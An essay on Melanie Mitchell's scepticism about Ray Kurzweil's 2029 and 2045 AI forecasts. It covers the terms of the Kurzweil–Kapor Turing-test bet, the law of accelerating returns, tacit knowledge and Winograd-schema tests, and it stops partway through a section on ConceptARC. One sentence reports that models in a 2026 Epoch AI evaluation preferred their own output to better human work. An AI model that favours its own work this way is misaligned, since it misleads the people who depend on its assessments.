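# Melanie Mitchell's doubts about Ray Kurzweil's AI forecasts, and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet on the Turing test

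## Kurzweil's forecasts and the rules of the bet

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who forecasts that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He expects people to merge with far more intelligent machines around 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. He is known for early work on text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesisers, and was a principal researcher at Google when his most recent book on the subject came out in 2024. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. In a Turing test, a judge communicates only by text and tries to tell a machine from a human.

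Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and professor at the Santa Fe Institute, examined Kurzweil's forecasts and the bet in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an introduction to the field for general readers. She doubted the reasoning behind the forecasts. According to SuperSummary's study guide, she wrote the book because popular claims of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can) conflicted with her sense that AI systems lacked basic human abilities. The prologue recounts a 2014 meeting at Google where Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who had supervised her doctorate, told the company's engineers that he was "terrified". He feared that the human qualities he most valued might turn out to be a matter of simple tricks, not that machines would turn hostile. His objections included Kurzweil's Singularity.

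Mitchell discusses the Singularity and the bet in the third chapter, "AI Spring", alongside Turing's test and its modern versions. The programmer Henrik Warne, in a review also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the whole book as her attempt to work out whether the Singularity is near, which she does by explaining how image recognition, game-playing and translation programs work. She has since added a preface on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. According to SuperSummary, she grants in the preface that LLMs do things earlier systems could not, but argues that her questions about common sense and abstraction remain unsettled.

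### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, and in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he replaced it with a parlour game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he restated the game with a man in the woman's place, so that a machine and a human each answer as a human would. This version became the Turing test. The human whom the judge must tell apart from the machine is called the foil.

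Turing's paper leaves most of the practical details open, including how long the questioning should last, who should do it, and what sort of person should serve as the foil. The two numbers people usually quote from it, five minutes and 70 per cent, come from a forecast about the year 2000, and Turing did not set them as a pass mark. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. A machine at that level would fool the interrogator at least three times in ten.

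Turing once said that the judge "should not be expert about machines". *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) explains this choice as a half-serious way of challenging critics who were sure of human superiority to let an ordinary person try to spot the machine. Using a non-expert judge also makes the test somewhat easier for the machine, which matters for the bet.

### Two dates, three claims

Kurzweil attaches two dates to his forecasts, but there are three separate claims in them, and the bet concerns only one.

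The oldest of these forecasts is that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil traces it to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and says he repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He believes a machine that validly passes will have mastered language and commonsense reasoning as humans have. He also expects that it would have to hide abilities far beyond those of the best humans in most fields, because solving every mathematical problem instantly, for example, would reveal that it was a machine.

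The second claim is AGI by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's prediction that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". Kurzweil has not always distinguished this from the first claim. "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029," he told the Moonshots podcast, as quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, although by his own 2024 account the 1999 prediction was about the Turing test. More recently he has distinguished the two. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of a January 2026 podcast, he says that passing the Turing test only means matching an ordinary person, while AGI requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. He has kept the 2029 date for AGI, although this standard is far beyond what any single human could meet.

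Kurzweil's third claim is the Singularity. He expects technology to connect the upper layers of the human brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and the nonbiological part of our minds to be far larger than the biological part by 2045. He borrows the word from mathematics and physics as a metaphor for a change too radical to comprehend with our present intelligence, and does not claim that the rate of progress will become infinite. His date has varied less than his estimate of how much intelligence will increase. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him on a billionfold increase, his 2024 book puts it in the millions, and the Lifeboat summary gives a factor of a thousand.

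Kurzweil bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his claim that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of growth itself rises. He has not moved either date. In an interview on the radio programme Science Friday, he said the 2029 event would probably come sooner but that he saw no reason to change the prediction, and that he was sticking with 2045. In September 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a news item on the Hungarian site itmania.hu, reported that he still stood by both dates.

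A machine could pass a Turing test in 2029 without being an AGI in the 2026 sense, and AGI could arrive without anyone merging with it. Kurzweil's website blurred the difference between passing the test and achieving AI when it reissued the rules of the bet in July 2020, as *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). The introductory line described the bet as being over whether artificial intelligence "will be achieved by 2029".

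### The terms and the stakes

The bet is the first entry on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's public register of long-term predictions. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) states the prediction: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor made the prediction, Kurzweil challenged it, and each wrote an essay supporting his side. Kapor argues that a machine without a body or human experience cannot impersonate someone who has both.

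The stakes total $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), the *Wired* article that launched Long Bets, gave the stake as $10,000. Long Bets only takes wagers at even odds, so each man probably put up $10,000. The foundation behind Long Bets invests the money until the bet is settled and keeps half of the growth to cover its costs.

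Under the detailed rules, "by 2029" means before the end of that year, not before it begins. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by then, and otherwise Kapor wins.

### Who runs the test and who takes part

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor and published them on his website in April 2002 as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). The rules leave most practical decisions to a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or designate someone to take it, and those two members choose the third. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone it considers qualified to represent a "middle ground" position. If either bettor is unavailable, the foundation also fills his seat and must try to find someone who shares his views.

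The committee writes the detailed procedures, aiming mainly to prevent cheating, and appoints three judges and three foils. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge faces four candidates, the three foils and one computer.

The rules require everyone on the human side to be a "Human", defined as a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether through an implant or an external computer. Genetic enhancement beyond the human level of 2001 is also excluded. A "Computer" may use any nonbiological technology, including software that emulates neurons, but no biological neurons. These definitions protect Kapor from a cyborg entering as the machine and Kurzweil from judges who use one AI to catch another.

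Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation may call a session before 2029, and whoever calls it supplies the computer. Kurzweil or a committee member must also provide or raise the money for any early session they call. If the foundation finds the early sessions too burdensome, it can limit them to two before the final one in 2029. The caller does not have to pay for the final session, and the rules do not specify who does. Kurzweil wins the bet if any session succeeds, and a failed early session costs his side only money because the bet continues.

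### The interviews

A session consists of at least three trials. In each trial, every judge interviews every candidate by text chat for two hours, compared with the five minutes in Turing's forecast. Each of the three judges spends eight hours interviewing per trial, for a total of 24 hours per trial and at least 72 hours per session.

All four candidates try to seem human, and none has to tell the truth. If they did, the computer could not answer a question about its childhood without revealing what it is. Kurzweil pointed out in his essay for the bet that the computer still has the harder job, because the human foils can draw on their own lives, while the computer has to invent a life and keep it consistent for two hours at a time.

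### How the judges score

After the interviews, each judge decides whether each of the four candidates is human or machine, then ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions.

- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The median is the middle one of a candidate's three ranks. Suppose the judges rank the candidates like this:

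| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The computer ties with foils B and C, which is enough to meet the second condition, even though no judge ranked it the most human of the four and the third judge ranked it last. If two judges also called it human, it passes.

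Now suppose the computer's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, so its median is 1. Each judge can give only one candidate a 1, and two of the three judges gave theirs to the computer, so every foil has a median of at least 2. The computer therefore fails, even if two judges called it human. The rules let a judge call all four candidates human and still rank the machine last, so the second condition excludes a machine that meets the first only because the judges were generous.

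The computer always succeeds with a median rank of 3 or 4, because it could fail only if two foils had medians of 4, and that would take four top ranks from three judges. It always fails with a median of 1. With a median of 2 it succeeds in the table, but it would fail if all three judges ranked the computer 2, foil A 4, foil B 3 and foil C 1, because it would beat only foil C.

Even a computer that imitated humans perfectly could fail the test. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition in about 56 per cent of trials (9 in 16).

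### What the rules leave open

That figure makes one gap in the rules more serious than it looks. A session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. With the same random rankings and three independent trials, and considering only the ranking condition, the computer would succeed about 92 per cent of the time if it had to pass one trial, 59 per cent if it had to pass at least two, and 18 per cent if it had to pass all three. The final paragraph of the rules, under which Kurzweil wins if a computer passes "as described above", reads most naturally as requiring a single trial, since both conditions apply to one round of voting. Kapor's side could reasonably reply that there would then be little point in holding three.

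It is also unclear whether the same judges and foils serve in every trial. Judges who met the same machine three times would have a good chance to learn its habits. The rules also don't specify whether the judges know that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine. If they do know, it would be odd for them to call all four human.

The definition of a Human is ambiguous. It plainly bars a judge from consulting a program during an interview, but read strictly, it might also exclude anyone whose thinking has already been improved by computers, which by 2029 could mean almost everyone. The committee would presumably read it as barring only the use of a program during an interview. Kurzweil and Kapor can also amend the rules by agreement, or the committee can if either is unavailable, but only to fix an inconsistency, an unfairness, a practical impossibility or a conflict with Turing's intent.

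The most consequential gap in the rules is probably the choice of judges. Kurzweil calls the rules much more difficult than other interpretations of the test, and on interview length they clearly are, but they do not require expert judges. The committee appoints three people "using its best judgment". In their essays for the bet, both men assumed a capable interrogator. Kurzweil wrote of a "competent" judge, and Kapor of a smart one "bent on exposing" the machine. But where the rules don't settle a question, the committee is supposed to follow Turing's 1950 paper, and the only interrogator whose skill Turing described there was an average one. The committee could cite the paper to justify choosing three ordinary members of the public, or the essays to justify choosing three people who know exactly where chatbots fail. Kurzweil and Kapor have one seat each on the committee, so the third member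 may well decide.

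## Whether exponential growth leads to human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's case for 2029 starts from hardware. Computing gets cheaper at a fairly steady exponential rate, so he can estimate when machines will match the brain's processing power, and he argues that the software will be ready at about the same time. The research project AI Impacts reconstructed the reasoning of his 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. With the hardware estimate from his 2002 essay for the bet, the argument has four premises:

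1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially, and when one technology reaches its limits another takes over.
2. Machines therefore match the brain's raw processing power before 2020.
3. Brain scanning and brain modelling also improve exponentially. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year.
4. Researchers will therefore understand the brain's methods well enough to copy them in software by the late 2020s.

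Kurzweil doesn't treat software as an afterthought. The 2005 book calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical".

### The law of accelerating returns

The law describes a feedback loop, in which each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design. An appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns this into two equations, where V is the speed of computation and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

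V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

More knowledge makes computers faster, and faster computers add to knowledge more quickly. If W is knowledge, the equations combine to give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially at a constant rate. Kurzweil considers this conservative and expects the growth rate itself to rise, because the effects of independent innovations multiply. For example, if a better circuit and a better algorithm each double a computer's speed, together they quadruple it.

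The model keeps c₂ constant, so a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, growth slows. In the extreme case, where c₂ falls in inverse proportion to W, knowledge and speed both grow only linearly. Nothing that drastic happened in chipmaking, although chipmakers also spent far more on research over time. But the history of chips provides little evidence about how quickly computing power turns into knowledge of how to build minds, which is what Kurzweil and his critics mostly disagree about.

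Kurzweil's own figures can be used to check whether growth speeds up. In his 2024 book, he writes that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005 and 1.6 trillion times as much as in 1959. The last row of the table comes from his 2005 book's calculation of the Singularity date. In that calculation, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ operations a second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s.

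| Period | Growth in computing per dollar | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 to 2005 | 140 million-fold | 20 months |
| 2005 to about 2023 | 11,200-fold | 16 months |
| Early 2030s to mid-2040s (forecast) | 1 billion-fold | 6 months |

The doubling time shortened, as the law implies, but not by much. In 2002 Kurzweil wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling every year. If he meant computing per dollar, eighteen years at that rate would have produced a 260,000-fold gain. The calculation for 2045 assumes a far sharper acceleration than anything in his data, but the 2029 date doesn't depend on that acceleration.

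Critics have often objected that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, must end. Kurzweil replies that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off, and that a new technology starts its own curve as the old one flattens. He traces exponential growth in computing power back to electromechanical devices of the 1880s, long before transistors. That is good evidence that the growth can continue through a change of technology, though it doesn't guarantee that a successor to the transistor will arrive on time.

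### Thirty years that count as 140

Kurzweil thinks people underestimate future progress because they assume change will continue at the pace they have recently experienced. To correct this, he converts future progress into years of progress at today's rate. In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), he wrote that the rate of "paradigm shift" doubles every decade, so the next thirty years would be like 140 years of progress at the 2002 rate.

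The arithmetic works only if each decade's final rate applies to the whole decade, which gives 20 + 40 + 80 = 140 years. Using each decade's starting rate gives 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is (10 / ln 2) × (2³ − 1), or about 101 years.

Kurzweil seems to have used the same shortcut for a more famous claim, which *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, that the 21st century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress". Counting each of the ten decades at its closing rate gives 20,460 years, while smooth doubling gives about 14,800. The shortcut therefore overstates the total by 39 per cent, as it did in the earlier case. Kurzweil also says in the 2002 reply that the previous 140 years were worth about 30 at the current rate. Smooth doubling makes them worth about 14, and even the shortcut gives only 20.

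None of this changes the forecast much. With smooth doubling, 140 years' worth of progress takes about 34 years instead of 30. The lack of a unit for progress matters more. One can measure a doubling of computing per dollar, but the rate of paradigm shift depends on which inventions one counts.

Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book that in the early 2020s we entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve". But an exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year, so it has no such part, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

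### Brain-scale hardware

In his 2002 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and he expected hardware that fast before 2020. The fastest supercomputers passed that speed in 2013, so his hardware forecast was right, at least for machines that only governments and large institutions could afford.

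In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says that a Google Cloud A3 virtual machine could perform 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in 2023, which would equal 1,300 brains by his estimate. That looks like the figure for a large cluster. A single A3 machine, which companies can rent by the hour, has eight Nvidia H100 chips that together perform roughly 1 to 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at the low precision AI uses. That is still about the computing power of one brain by Kurzweil's estimate.

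Mitchell doubts that matching the brain's processing power would be enough. Her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* describes four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, including the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. Kurzweil had answered a similar point from Kapor in 2002. He agreed that the brain isn't the whole of human thinking but said it was the bulk of it, because the hormonal system is orders of magnitude simpler and works at very low bandwidth. This is a reasonable answer to the question of how much processing the body adds, but a weaker one to the question of how much people learn by having a body. On that question, Kurzweil could only predict that machines would have bodies too.

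### Whether software keeps up

The best-known objection to Kurzweil is probably that cheaper hardware doesn't automatically produce better software. Mitchell seems to report this objection from others. According to Warne's summary of her book, the introductory chapters explain the exponential argument and then mention sceptics who say it applies more to hardware than to software. AI Impacts found a related gap in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He argues that software will develop fast, but he never compares its speed with that of hardware or measures it in years, so it is unclear why the two should be ready together.

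Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves developed the objection in a 2011 article. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen saw three possible sources of human-level software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent of the brain created from scratch. He thought sufficient understanding was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration of science. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from an anatomical diagram without knowing how the parts work together. They called this difficulty the "complexity brake". In terms of Kurzweil's equations, they expected c₂ to fall as the problems got harder.

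In his reply, *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen didn't appear to have read his 2005 book. He said he had written the book specifically to respond to such criticisms, including the charge that software is "stuck in the mud". His main answer is that engineers can take the methods from the brain itself. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he predicted that researchers would ultimately scan all of the brain's tens of trillions of connections and replicate its methods.

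He also argues that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. In 2002 he put the genome's design information at 23 million bytes. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes him as saying 50 million bytes, compressed from 800 million. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he gives a range of 30 to 100 million bytes and says the design is about a billion times simpler than the brain it produces.

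All of these figures are small by the standards of modern software, so the differences between them hardly matter. But a small design isn't necessarily easy to discover. The genome also produces a brain only inside a living cell and a developing body, which supply much of the machinery. Skepticblog points out that Kurzweil and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agree that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. Researchers would have to study the brain itself, so the question is again how fast neuroscience advances.

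AI progressed without first needing advances in neuroscience. The neural networks in LLMs are only loosely inspired by the brain and get their abilities from their training text. Kurzweil recalls that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt told him in 1964 that adding layers to a simple neural network would let it handle far more complexity. But networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than anyone had for decades. By Kurzweil's figures, computing per dollar rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. In his 2024 book, he describes the ability to solve problems "without understanding them" as a key advantage of neural networks.

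That is very different from the plan to scan the brain and copy its methods, and it makes the third and fourth premises seem largely unnecessary. It also weakens Allen's objection, since the complexity brake only slows people who need to understand the brain first. Kurzweil did get part of this alternative right. In 2002 he rejected systems of hand-written rules in favour of pattern recognition, and he expected AIs to learn partly from the large amount of human interaction on the web. Even the genome argument looks better, because the code that defines an LLM is short compared with what the model learns.

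Researchers have also tried to measure software progress directly. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power required to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. On that measure, software has improved faster than hardware. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, and that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. The simple objection that hardware improves rapidly while software does not is therefore wrong for language models, although much of the software progress depended on having more hardware. These studies also measure how efficiently a model learns to predict text, not how close it is to human intelligence.

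### Mitchell's own doubts, and Hofstadter's fear

Mitchell herself is more concerned with how people judge AI. Her book's "take-home message", as quoted in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, is that we "overestimate AI advances and underestimate the complexity of our own intelligence". She supports this with the field's history. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. John McCarthy, another founder, later admitted that AI had been harder than they thought. Mitchell gives no date of her own for human-level AI. According to SuperSummary, she ends the chapter on Kurzweil by asking whether the current boom is a real turning point or another peak before a slump.

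Her 2021 paper offers an explanation for the repeated over-optimism. Researchers treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, although the remaining steps may be different in kind. This was a fair criticism of chess and Go programs, which could do nothing else, but it applies less well to LLMs, which write, translate and program with the same network.

Mitchell's updated preface cites forecasts from Claude Shannon's in 1961 to Sam Altman's in 2025. In it, she says that recent progress still relies on the neural-network mechanisms in her book, scaled up with more data and computing. This helps Kurzweil's case at least as much as it hurts it, because if old methods improved this much with more computing power, hardware mattered more than his critics thought.

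Kurzweil answers the record of over-optimistic AI forecasts with cases in which experts were too pessimistic. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that getting a computer to describe the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research and was at least two decades away. The next month, Google presented a system that could do it. Kurzweil chose this example himself, so it is weak evidence of how often experts are too pessimistic, but opinion has moved towards his view. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast for human-level AI was around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had reached 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026. The failed predictions of the 1960s are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is wrong.

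Hofstadter took Kurzweil more seriously than Mitchell did. She has said that his fear came partly from reading Kurzweil's books, and that he kept hoping none of what they described would happen in his children's lifetime. He had long believed that human-level AI was far off. Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov weakened that belief, and it weakened further when expert listeners mistook a piece by a music program called EMI for Chopin.

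LLMs changed Hofstadter's mind again. In a 2023 interview he said that his beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse humanity, although an essay he published at about the same time was far more dismissive of their output. After decades of studying human thought, he came to believe that he had overestimated how hard it was to mechanise, which is the reverse of the error Mitchell warns about. His change of mind doesn't show that Kurzweil's dates are right.

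### Three years before the deadline

Kurzweil restated his 2029 forecast in June 2024, after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus misread one of his remarks as postponing AGI to perhaps 2032. In an email that Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil said he had not revised or redefined his prediction, and that his standard for AGI was still an educated human. His remark was about matching the best human poets, which he considers a higher standard. Marcus still predicts that AGI won't arrive by 2029. The itmania.hu report of September 2026 cites no new interview and relies on the 2024 book, so it is weak evidence of what Kurzweil has said since his January 2026 podcast, where he set a much higher standard for AGI.

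In 2026, AI progressed faster on the most difficult intellectual work than most sceptics expected, producing results that very few educated humans could match. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how much time computers need to solve certain logic problems, with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

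However, when the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

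Epoch employs specialists, so its standard is probably higher than Kurzweil's standard of an educated human, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But Kurzweil's 2024 definition of AGI requires a system to manage any cognitive task, and a model that can prove theorems but can't identify which of its findings matter doesn't meet it. The gap is much smaller than a reader of Mitchell's 2019 book would have expected. Whether it closes by 2029 depends less on the price of computing, which Kurzweil has predicted well, than on whether more computing and better training can also fix the models' judgement.

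## What passing a Turing test requires and what it would show

In his essay for the bet, *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a computer could not impersonate a human being because it had never lived like one. People have bodies, and they constantly perceive and act on their surroundings. Their emotions shape what they can think, and they can reflect on themselves. A computer has no such experiences, and Kapor thought a smart judge could expose it by asking about them. His case against Kurzweil had little to do with how fast computers would improve.

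In a point-by-point reply, Kurzweil predicted that machines would have bodies. He agreed that emotion is at least as basic as cognition and called responding to it the most complex thing people do, but he saw no reason why researchers couldn't understand and reproduce it. He also distinguished whether a machine is conscious from whether it can behave as conscious beings do, for example by reflecting on itself, and a Turing test measures only that behaviour.

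That last reply is a good one, and it applies to more than consciousness. Santa Fe Institute's *Could AI ever truly understand?* gives the example that ChatGPT can use the word "tickle" in a sentence but cannot feel a tickle. Lacking the sensation may matter a great deal to whether ChatGPT understands the word, but a judge who can only read its messages will notice the lack only if it changes what ChatGPT writes.

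### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Kapor's strongest argument gives a reason why it would. It concerns tacit knowledge, which is what people know from experience but do not, or cannot, write down:

1. Most human knowledge is tacit, especially knowledge of physical, perceptual and emotional experience.
2. Tacit knowledge isn't in books, so a machine that learns from text can't acquire it.
3. A smart judge can expose the gap by asking questions in text.
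4. A machine that learns from text will therefore fail.

Kapor objected to Kurzweil's idea that machines could acquire knowledge by reading scanned books. He expected this to produce, at best, a machine with a library's worth of facts but conspicuous gaps. Kurzweil called this Kapor's most compelling argument and agreed that most experience isn't book learning. He replied that machines with bodies would also learn by dealing with people directly and by observing human interaction over the web.

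He may have conceded too much. LLMs learned to converse mainly from text, without bodies. The second premise is the weak one, because people can put knowledge into a text without stating it. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few of them could explain why. A model can learn this rule without an explanation, because nearly all books follow it and the model learns to predict their sentences. Models can probably learn much of what people know about kitchens or embarrassment in the same way.

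Whether this counts as tacit knowledge depends on the definition. According to the short review in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Budding argued in 2025 that LLMs can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. His definition concerns how a system's internal states are structured. Davies had denied that neural networks have tacit knowledge in this sense.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, defend a view closer to Kapor's. They discuss physicists who explained how they had decided to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. The physicists relied largely on what they had learned in conversation within a closed group of experts, and Collins and Thorne argue that LLMs have no access to such conversations. This is a convincing example of knowledge that isn't written down. But it wouldn't help a judge in the bet much,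 because most human foils wouldn't know which papers gravitational-wave physicists ignore either.

The third premise is also hard to reconcile with the second. A question can expose the machine only if the human foils can answer it in text, and if they can, other people have probably written down similar answers. The argument works best for questions too odd for anyone to have answered before, such as whether it is harder, using one hand, to peel a boiled egg or to fold a fitted sheet. Anyone who has handled eggs and sheets can form a view, but a machine without hands has to infer an answer from what people have written about other things.

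*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared the conceptual knowledge of people and LLMs. It found that models could learn about emotion from language alone, but that their knowledge of sensation and movement was poor. This supports Kapor's point about the body but counts against his point about emotion, which he had listed among the things people don't write down.

Language conveys even sensory knowledge to some extent. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* cites brain studies in which blind-from-birth and sighted people shared a form of colour knowledge derived from language, while the sighted people also had a second form derived from seeing. A blind human foil could presumably still convince a judge that they were human, so lacking a sense wouldn't necessarily reveal that a contestant was a machine.

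Recent models still differ from people in how they ground abstract concepts, meaning how they connect these concepts to things like sensations, feelings and social life. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 LLMs, asking them to list the properties of concepts, and found that the gap was large and consistent. A judge who knew about the gap might be able to exploit it, although a pattern that is clear across many answers could be hard to spot in a single conversation.

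Kurzweil also wrote that an AI would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, because it has no human past and an invented life is harder to defend than a real one. This seems too strong. Novelists and undercover police officers sustain invented lives without being more intelligent than everyone else, and an LLM has many real lives to borrow from. But he was right that passing the test requires something that ordinary intelligence doesn't. The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* draws the natural conclusion that failing is poor evidence that a system isn't intelligent, even if passing is good evidence that it is.

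### Common sense and the burned hamburger

Mitchell's doubt resembles Kapor's, but she is more interested in whether machines understand than in whether they can impersonate us. She begins her book's chapters on language with a short story about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but most readers are sure of the answer because they know how restaurants work and how angry customers behave. She argues that language constantly depends on such background knowledge and that machines lacked it. When she had software translate the story, it mishandled the idioms and the tone.

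A right answer from a current model would prove little, because the story has been in print since 2019. Researchers have instead used large sets of Winograd schemas, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences containing a pronoun that only background knowledge can resolve. Mitchell's essay in Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021), includes this pair:

- I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full.
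- I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was empty.

"It" is the cup in the first sentence and the bottle in the second. The grammar is the same in both, so the reader has to know what pouring does. Mitchell considers the human judge a weakness of Turing's test, and the schemas don't need one.

Guessing gets half of these right. The program that won a 2016 competition scored 58 per cent, and GPT-3 scored nearly 90 per cent in 2020. By late 2021 the best models scored about 97 per cent on one widely used set, roughly the same as people.

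Mitchell didn't accept this as evidence of understanding, because some schemas allow shortcuts. In "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster," a model that has only learned to associate sports cars with speed will correctly answer that "it" is the sports car. If "faster" is changed to "slower," the model will also be right if it associates mail trucks with slowness. Swapping the vehicles in the original sentence could expose the shortcut, because the model would still choose the sports car when the right answer is the mail truck.

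In 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to fix this with WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 sentences from which they had removed those that a fairly simple program could solve. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), people scored 94 per cent and the best model at the time 79 per cent, while GPT-4, now several generations old, later reached 87.5 per cent. Mitchell was already sceptical of such gains in 2021, citing a study in which models did much worse than people when they got credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right. Some of that drop may come from the scoring method, since a model that gets 90 per cent of single sentences right could get as few as 80 per cent of pairs right. But a system that understood pouring would rarely get one sentence of a pair right and the other wrong.

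From this history she drew a conclusion much like Kapor's. She wrote that understanding language requires understanding the world and that "a machine exposed only to language cannot gain such an understanding." She suggested that machines might first need the basic grasp of objects, space and time that some cognitive scientists think humans are born with. A year earlier, she had been more cautious in her workshop report *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020), noting that the role of the body in understanding remained controversial.

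LLMs have since progressed a long way without anyone building in such a foundation. In the 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell said "I never would've dreamed it" about what training on huge amounts of human language and images had achieved. She still thinks the models learn and reason very differently from people. But her 2021 claim is now much harder to defend if "understanding" means being able to answer questions about the world, and harder to test if it means something else.

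### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell's research group has looked for a way to test it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 480 puzzles from a set called ConceptARC and compared the results with those of people in an earlier study. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve simple concepts such as "inside and outside". OpenAI's o3 solved 77 per cent of the puzzles when given the grids as tables of numbers, compared with 73 per cent for people.

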